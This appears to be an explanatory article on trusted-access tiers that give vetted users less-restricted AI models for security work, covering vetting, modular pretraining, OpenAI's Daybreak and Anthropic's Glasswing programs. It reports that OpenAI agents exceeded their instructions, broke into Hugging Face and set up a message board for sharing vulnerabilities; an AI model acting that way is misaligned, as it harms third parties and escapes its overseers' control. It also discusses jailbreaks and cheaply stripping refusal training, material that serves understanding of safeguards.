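# Trusted-access tiers: giving vetted users hazardous AI capabilities

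## What a trusted-access tier is

A trusted-access tier is a level of access to an AI model that offers more capability or fewer restrictions than the public gets, and that the developer opens only to users it has approved. Since 2026, the leading developers have run these tiers for computer security and biology. Both fields are dual-use, meaning that the same skills can be used to protect or to harm. Someone who can find a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in, and much of what a laboratory must know to make a vaccine would also help it make a weapon.

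OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer about to patch a product would type this, and so would a thief who has copied somebody else's program. A filter that receives only the text must therefore block both people or serve both. The developer can make the filter stricter, but then it refuses more requests from programmers and thieves alike. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this with what it calls a safety margin, a zone around clearly harmful requests in which its filters knowingly block some harmless ones too. It made that zone larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Monitoring an account over weeks gives a developer more evidence, but only after the model has already answered many questions.

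In a trusted-access tier, the developer uses evidence from outside the text of a request. It vets applicants by checking who they are, what they want the capability for, and whether they can keep it secure. The developer can still admit someone who will misuse the capability (a false acceptance) or turn away someone who would not (a false rejection). Each of these mistakes matters more than a filter's mistake, because one decision about a person applies to all of that person's later requests.

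### What a tier changes

Developers normally use two layers of protection to keep a model from giving the public hazardous answers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. System-level safeguards are separate software, usually classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), that screen requests and answers and can block either. A developer can lift one layer and leave the other in place.

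The clearest numbers come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), an announcement about its Daybreak program for cyber defenders. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on, and with 2.0% for approved users whose tier removes the system-level safeguards. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to do better at specialized security work, complied with 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only requests near the dangerous end, so the half-point gain probably understates how useful the lighter tier is to someone who analyzes malware or checks a patch.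 The test also measures the models' willingness to help, not their skill.

A tier can change the model itself, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber. A developer can also do this by removing a capability from the public version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal training and classifiers leave the underlying capability intact, so a user who gets around them gets all of it. The thorough remedy would be to train a separate model for each kind of user and leave hazardous texts out of the training data for users who should not have that capability. Five kinds of user would require five training runs, which nobody wants to pay for at the scale of the largest models.

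Their alternative needs one run. They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each hazardous subject. When the network trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time (half the time, in their main experiment). After training, the output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

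where $E_1$ is the shared block, which is always on, each other $E_i$ is a module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 if not. A tier is then nothing more than a row of switches. In a model of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching a module off left the model about as weak in that subject as a model that had never seen the texts. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the lost subjects with a little extra training, and this worked less well than it does on models from which developers have tried to erase knowledge afterwards.

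The method has limits, some of which would apply to any method of this kind. General knowledge still helps a model predict text on a topic that was removed or never seen. In an earlier test on children's stories, the model with one story topic switched off predicted that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. For a model that had never seen the topic, the figure was 65%. Roland and colleagues also expect an adversary with much more data or computing power to recover part of what they removed. Their largest model is also small, at 5 billion parameters.

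A developer can also leave the model unchanged and restrict the form in which people receive the results of its work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms of a scheme that, together with Project Glasswing, gives security professionals access to the company's stronger models. A security firm may apply to use the model on its clients' systems if the firm's own staff operate it. The client receives a finished product, such as a report of findings or a repaired program, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The rule is meant to limit downstream access, which is the use of a capability by people the approved customer passes it to, such as staff, contractors or clients. A report of findings can still do damage if the wrong person gets it, but that person cannot use the model to examine a different target.

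### What a developer checks

Identity verification confirms that a person or organization is who it claims to be, but doesn't show what it intends to do. It lets the developer trace misuse to a user and stop banned users from returning under a new name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, lists it for those two reasons. An affiliation check confirms whether the applicant belongs to the company, university or agency named on the form. This gives the developer an institution to hold responsible, but it puts independent researchers at a disadvantage whatever their merits.

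Purpose is harder to check. An applicant describes the intended work, and the developer can judge whether the description is plausible and fits the applicant's record, but it can hardly prove in advance that the applicant will do that work. The last check, on the security of the applicant's own systems, addresses the risk that a thief will steal an honest user's credentials. Approved users are attractive targets because of what they have access to.

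Anthropic asks applicants for details about the organization, the person applying, and their security work. Applicants must also attest, in a signed statement, that they have the security controls their tier requires. A developer that relies on an attestation is taking the applicant's word. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the security of others. This is a judgment about benefit, so an entirely trustworthy applicant could still fail it.

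Some other terms come from older vetting systems. Know your customer (KYC) is a duty, taken from banking, to identify customers, judge their risk and keep monitoring what they do after approval. In delegated vetting, the developer relies on another body to vet users. For example, a professional association might accredit security researchers. A usage agreement consists of the contract terms and signed statements that limit what an approved user may do.

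### Between release and withholding

Trusted-access tiers let a developer give a hazardous model to some users, rather than to everyone or no one. The decision about how widely to release a model usually starts from a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets capability thresholds and says what it will do when a model crosses one. OpenAI defines two thresholds for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for instance, it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges the safeguards insufficient,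 it can recommend different conditions of release, and an obvious one is to limit the model to fewer users.

The framework allows three kinds of argument that malicious users will not cause severe harm. The developer can argue that these users cannot get the capability out of the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that the people who get access will not misuse the model. The third argument is called "trust-based access". To support the first two, OpenAI proposes attacks by hired testers, public bounties for breaking the safeguards, and measurements of how many violations the monitors catch. For trust-based access it proposes only one assessment, which is to widen the group of users step by step and look for abuse. A developer can test its filter by attacking it before release, but it mostly learns whether it chose its customers well from how they behave once they have access.

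Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties safeguards to capability levels. It lists user verification as a possible measure and says that small, private deployments may carry much less risk than large, public ones. That seems right in that fewer users means fewer chances of misuse, but less so if those users are the ones thieves most want to rob. These documents change quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026. Developers can also take stronger measures than a tier. For its Astra model, OpenAI paused even internal work that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements.

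Outside evaluators also receive special access, but while customers in a trusted-access tier use the model for their own work, evaluators test what it can do, ideally before release, so that the developer and the public can judge the risk. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access by how much of the model they can see and change. Black-box access means sending requests and reading answers, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access includes the full internals and the freedom to retrain the model. Deeper access helps researchers measure danger but is of little use to someone defending a network. Evaluators need vetting too, because they sometimes work with a version of the model that refuses nothing, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious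 evaluator could use it in an attack.

### Where the idea comes from

The principle behind trusted-access tiers predates the programs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers treat a model as a tool as well as information to publish or keep secret. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file. Limiting what users can do is harder when sharing information about a dual-use technology, because they end up knowing either too little to do anything with it or enough to do everything. Shevlane's example is a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the whole system.

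Structured access means a controlled interaction that prevents the user from doing harm with the system and from altering or copying it to escape the controls. Some controls are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for granting access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from its training data, or vet users and reject those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Shevlane already mentioned different levels of access for different kinds of user, and cited GPT-3, which OpenAI made available only to approved users, as an early case. The essay compares structured access to the screening of orders by laboratories that make DNA. Shevlane also raises the objection that structured access puts power in developers' hands, and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

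Such control works best when the developer keeps the model on its own computers. A developer can build some of it into a copy that runs on the user's machine, for instance with a license key or encrypted parameters, but Shevlane considers this much harder to enforce, and the developer cannot directly monitor what the user does. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot choose or watch its users. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that a host can still monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, repair the safeguards, or retire the model after release. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over every copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the refusal training of a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200 of computing. They also insist on deciding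 how capable a system may become separately from who may have a given capability, and they would leave it to regulatory bodies to draw the tiers.

Structured access is chiefly a way of keeping harm out. In 2025 a proposal for cybersecurity under the name of differential access shifted the weight toward getting the capability to defenders, and sooner than attackers get it. It offers three approaches along a scale of rising danger:

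- Promote access, for modest capabilities: release them widely, open weights included, and actively help defenders to take them up.
- Manage access, for the middle range: sort users into tiers by how well they can protect the capability and how much depends on them. A maker of operating systems might get a model with minimal safeguards, a smaller security firm one that demonstrates a single exploit but will not plan a campaign, and the public the ordinary version.
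- Deny by default, for capabilities that would give a small criminal group the reach of a state: admit a select few, under close watch. The holder of the model might even keep it entirely and test other organizations' defenses as a service.

Even under the strictest approach, developers look for some way to equip defenders, because refusing everyone does not stop attackers. Attackers can use a weaker open-weight model, steal a stronger one, or, if they work for a state, build their own. A developer that locks out defenders gives them no chance to prepare for these attacks.

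The argument assumes that attackers will get the capability before long and that defenders can make good use of a head start. Both assumptions are reasonable for software, where a patch can fix a vulnerability, but the second is weaker for biology. Google draws the same contrast when it discusses how closely developers should guard their models. It cites the prospect of automated defense against cyberattacks and the difficulty of building defenses against certain biological and chemical threats. The strategy also has a drawback within cybersecurity. The organizations best able to protect a powerful tool tend to be rich, while water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets with little money or staff. The proposal would favor software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others, but this helps only if the benefits reach those poorer organizations.

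### The questions to ask of any program

The developer, which also earns money from each approval, may decide who gets access, or a government may. Either may also delegate the vetting and the decision to a third party.

Identity is the easiest thing for the vetting body to check, but it is the least informative about what someone will do. A program that checks only identity makes its users traceable but provides little evidence of whether to trust them.

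After approving a user, a developer can monitor requests, narrow the user's access or withdraw it. Authorities that regulate trade in controlled goods similarly use end-use checks, which are inspections before or after a sale to verify that the buyer will use or is using the goods where and as declared. Customers may resist having their AI requests monitored, since a security firm's requests can expose its clients' weaknesses. Some ask for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their requests and the model's answers. This protects the clients but leaves the developer with much less to review later. Anthropic requires data retention in its program by default but exempts some organizations.

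False rejections come to light because the people a program wrongly turns away have every reason to complain. Wrongful admissions are harder to spot, since a customer who should have been rejected looks like any other and may go unnoticed until the harm is done or a monitor detects something.

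## OpenAI's Daybreak program for cyber defenders

OpenAI began its cybersecurity program on February 5, 2026, with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest cybersecurity model at the time, could work on its own for hours or even days, and the company warned that the model's automatic monitors might interrupt honest security professionals. Individuals could avoid some of these interruptions by passing an automated identity check. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model had to express interest in an invitation-only program. Approved users still had to follow the usual rules, which forbid stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without authorization.

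### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI announced the program's first expansion on April 14 in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It was opening the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. The model could also help reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts need to do this with suspected malware. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

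Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named seventeen companies that had joined, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7, as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes sample answers that show how the access levels differ. When asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in a common web framework, the public version of GPT-5.5 blocked or declined the request. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live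 internet address, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and confirmed on a local test server that it worked. OpenAI had trained the new model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

On August 10, OpenAI reorganized the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added the specialized models, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. There was plenty of demand for both. OpenAI had set the public safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were running into high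 refusal rates from leading models. Blue therefore restored some of the access that defenders had lost to the stricter public safeguards.

OpenAI released its newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use such an exploit to take full control of it. The Linux total was more than five times the number researchers reached with GPT-5.6 Sol in a July study. OpenAI first gave the model to a select group of Red customers and said it would extend access to the rest over the following weeks.

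### What each tier opens

The table below shows access by tier as OpenAI listed it in late November 2026. "Standard" means the customer has no approval or has left Daybreak switched off. "Reduced refusals" means the models refuse fewer security requests, though some safeguards remain even in Red.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
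| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Red-approved organizations | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already had approval |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
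| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval for this model |

Under the exception in the second row, staff who have only Blue enabled can get reduced refusals on those three models if their organization has Red approval.

Blue offers less on the newest models than it did in August, when it lifted safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI had just built its specialized one. A customer with only Blue now gets the same treatment as the public on GPT-6 Astra and all models in the 6.1 and 6.2 generations. This affects independent researchers most. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organizations, although it has made exceptions for some individuals. Even an independent researcher with an excellent record therefore has no regular route to the newest models with reduced refusals.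 This may change, since Shao reports that OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra through Blue to more organizations and individual researchers.

### From application to a working request

Any employee can start an organization's application for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organization's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do, and the account it expects to use. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form, also asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. Applicants must be willing to answer further questions before and after they receive access.

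According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the administrator applies for Red through the power company's account representative at OpenAI. Persona, an outside verification firm, may then carry out a Know Your Business check, the equivalent of KYC for organizations. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability internally. The guide doesn't describe these internal checks, although OpenAI would have to judge at this stage what the applicant wants the model for. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

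If OpenAI approves the company, the confirmation specifies which models, users and accounts are covered. OpenAI limits approval for Blue to an authorized person or service, a particular workspace or project, a model, and the product used to access that model. Approval for Blue does not include access to Red.

Daybreak is off by default, so nothing has changed yet for the security team. If the team's own software will reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the owner of the company's API account must enable Red for a specific project. The default project is not eligible, and someone who only manages the project cannot change the setting. The engineers then need an access key from that project, and each request must select both Red and the model, since choosing Red does not switch the model. If the team uses Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through a ChatGPT login, a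 workspace owner must enable access for the right group of staff, and each of them must also turn on a switch before making a request. These steps take work, but they prevent the power company's other employees, and any chatbot it runs for customers, from accidentally using a model that refuses less.

Finally, the team tests the connection. In an earlier edition of the onboarding guide, OpenAI suggested asking for a working exploit for a published flaw and trying it only on a local machine. It now suggests asking for a summary of a short security checklist. An answer confirms that the request reached the right model, but doesn't show whether the model refuses fewer requests, because the public version would answer too.

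A company also needs OpenAI's specific approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies the required security setup before access begins. Every Red customer must enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through their employer's identity system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber API requests must also come from internet addresses the customer has listed, so someone who stole the access key would still need to send requests from one of those addresses.

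### Controls on approved accounts

OpenAI tightened its login rules as the models became more permissive. In May it announced that, from June 1, individuals with access to the most permissive models would need stronger account protection. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. Since September 1, OpenAI has required every individual in Daybreak to use a physical security key. The key responds only to the genuine website, so a criminal who captures a password on a fake login page still cannot get in. These measures protect users' accounts from thieves but do not stop a dishonest user who has a security key from logging in.

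OpenAI relies on monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal attestations to guard against dishonest users. In August, it said it was still working on better monitoring. Even approved users could not do some things, whatever their explanation. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block activities including credential theft, hiding from detection, keeping a foothold in a hacked system, deploying malware, and exploiting third parties' systems.

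Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions. OpenAI was dealing with such a case when it launched the two tiers. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios reported that two employees told a security conference the agents had set up a message board to share information about vulnerabilities. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but acknowledged that reduced safeguards add to the risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It urged Daybreak customers to run their agents in isolated environments and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the later model to stay within the scope researchers set.

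Security firms have good reasons to want zero data retention, but in April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models for customers whose use it could not see, particularly those who came through another company's platform. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which customers must request separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how the arrangement reduces safety. The existing safeguards evaluated each exchange alone, but some serious risks become visible only across several exchanges. For instance, an attacker could ask for the parts of an attack one at a time.

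OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which has been in preview since August 19. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal while preserving the protections of zero data retention. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI now generally requires Private Safety Processing for API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. The system is a sensible compromise, but it probably leaves investigators with less evidence, because someone who receives only a warning cannot reread the conversation to check whether the system misjudged a legitimate test.

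The last control is that Daybreak customers may use the models only for internal security work and may not resell or pass on access, though whether this ban is legally enforceable is a separate question. Security companies that want to use the models to serve clients need a different agreement. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program that lets members such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into their products and services. Clients benefit from the partner's work but don't get access to the underlying model.

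### What the completion-rate test measures

OpenAI supports the case for two tiers with its test of advanced requests, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which customers had been using since May, completed 57.3%. Researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response.

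One published example is a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, might need this to learn what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop. A thief could use it to hijack accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

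OpenAI wrote the test itself and no customer took part, so the model's willingness to answer doesn't show how often approved users misuse it. A 95.0% answer rate is as useful to an attacker who has slipped through the vetting as to a penetration tester. The announcement omits the number of requests in the test, so readers cannot tell how much weight to put on the half-point difference between Blue and the public version.

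The specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did not outperform GPT-5.6 Sol on every test. OpenAI found it better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one benchmark, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. In a harder exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 steps, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. A team that mainly reviews code and writes up findings may therefore lose little by staying in Blue, at least with models of that generation. The specialized model is worth using when a team has to prove that an attack works.

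### Objective criteria or chosen partners

OpenAI calls the principle behind the program "democratized access". In its April announcement, the company argued that the danger of a cyber capability depends on the user as well as the model, so access should grow with evidence about the user. It wanted to use clear and objective criteria, such as identity verification and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and to automate the process over time. It rejected having its staff pick partners by hand because it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Hand-picking could also exclude a small water utility, which has as much right to protect itself as a large bank but is much less likely to know anyone at an AI company.

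This is a good argument for the lower tier, where applicants are numerous and the added capability is modest. It is less convincing for the upper tier, where OpenAI in practice selects partners instead of applying its principle. A computer can match a face to a passport, but deciding whether someone's plan for an exploit is honest takes judgment, and OpenAI has not automated that. It reviews organizations for Red, requires another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and first gave that model to a small group it chose. It also judges how much an applicant could help others' security, which is hardly an objective criterion.

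Automation also has a drawback for rejected applicants. As OpenAI described it in August, the verification process allowed no retries or appeals after a refusal, and support staff could neither overrule the result nor explain it. Objective rules protect applicants from favoritism, but applicants who cannot find out which rule they failed have no way to correct a mistake.

On the application form, OpenAI concedes that its measures will not prevent all misuse but says that identity and use-case checks, together with its other safeguards, meaningfully reduce the risk. The claim is reasonable, but OpenAI does not estimate by how much.

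### Subsidies and published numbers

Access does little for small defenders if they cannot afford the models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced on September 3 that the company would commit $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support. OpenAI gives priority to US water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, and the volunteers and staff who maintain open-source software, and it plans to extend the offer to partner countries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company hopes recipients will use it within six months. The program may therefore cost OpenAI well under $1 billion, and some recipients may become paying customers afterwards.

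A small utility with credit may also lack someone who can judge a reported flaw and install the fix. OpenAI has started a pilot to address this with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives thousands of American public bodies threat information and help after attacks. The pilot combines access with guided training for a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders.

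The same announcement has the only public count of approvals. By early September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, in which thousands of defenders used Daybreak. The announcement does not give separate counts for Blue and Red. OpenAI does not say, there or on its help pages, how many applicants it has refused, how many approvals it has revoked, or how many approved users it has caught misusing a model. Without the number of applications, it is impossible to tell from the 2,000 approvals how strict the vetting is.

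In one publicly known case, OpenAI told individual users in August that it had corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected accounts. The error had probably let some people through without a proper check. OpenAI apologized and invited the users to reapply under the current requirements, without guaranteeing approval. It did not say how many accounts lost access or whether anyone had misused that access before it was removed.

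## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with far fewer users than OpenAI did. In early April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave it to about 50 organizations instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

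Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general ability with code, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its weak points. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company feared attacks on the software behind banking, medical care, logistics, energy and transport. Anthropic explained in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it withheld the model mainly because no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Through the project, Anthropic tried to get important software repaired before someone else released a similar model without such safeguards.

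On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Many of them worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were sparsely represented in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

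OpenAI had rejected this kind of hand-picking in April. Anthropic's criterion directs the model to places where one repair protects many people, but it does not address whether a partner's employees are honest or its systems secure. Each new partner therefore also had to meet security requirements before it got access. People outside the program had already gained access to Mythos Preview in April. The June announcement does not list the requirements, but Anthropic has since moved Glasswing members into the top tier of its application program, whose requirements are published.

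### What the partners found

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The partners' total of 10,000 is their own count. Anthropic published better-tested figures for a separate Mythos Preview scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that 6,202 of its findings were serious. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be both real and serious. If the same share holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sees no clear public precedent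 for Glasswing's volume of findings and validated severity rate. However, the validation covers only the open-source sample, not the partners' total.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches released without a public notice. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists, write a report, and design and distribute a patch.

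Companies that scanned their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. They could change the code themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

These results are good evidence that Mythos Preview finds real flaws, but weaker evidence that restricting it made the public safer. The safety benefit depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Projects that cannot patch flaws in time gain little from learning about them early. Anthropic has since put more money into repairs, including a fund that offers $35 million in credits for open-source security.

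### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some of which Anthropic lifted for Mythos. Anthropic has kept this division in later generations, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

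The cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user.

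Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system, which Fable blocks.
- High-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which Fable also blocks, although security professionals do it every day.
- Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, much of which Fable blocks as part of the safety margin.
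- Benign work, such as debugging and fixing known flaws, which Fable should allow but sometimes blocks by mistake.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests, even when they included any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request to get around safeguards). A US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend the model, which returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

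SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner whose team saw legitimate security prompts trigger the safeguards significantly more often than 5% of the time. Even ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a catalogued flaw, frequently sent the request to Opus 4.8. The practitioner took 5% to be the rate of mistaken blocks, but Anthropic's figure covers all blocks, mistaken or not, across all sessions, including those of the many customers who never mention security. The rate for a security team could therefore be many times higher even with an overall rate below 5%.

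thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an independent commentary, defends the trade-off on the ground that the public's alternative to Fable was never Mythos. It was Opus, so a user whom Fable sends back to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than one who has only Opus. This is convincing for most customers. A malware analyst whose every second request falls back gains much less from Fable and has a stronger reason to seek approval.

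Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports some improvement. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score on a test set of harmful cyber requests. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic now lets the public search source code for flaws, but still blocks searches of compiled programs. This is a sensible dividing line because defenders usually have the source code of what they protect and attackers often do not. The exception is open-source software, where everyone has the source code.

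### From invitation to application

Project Glasswing could not grow indefinitely by invitation, as Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need advanced cyber tools. It had already opened the Cyber Verification Program that spring, with a single level of access to its public models. On October 6 it divided the program into three tiers and added the Mythos models. The table shows the terms in early December 2026.

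| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit and attack-tool development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
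| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

The top tier is for red teams that test things like flight systems, power grids and transfers between banks. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A company does not qualify just because it operates a power grid, since most of its defensive work fits in the lowest tier.

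In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will mostly catch careless people, since an approved user who means harm has no reason to say so.

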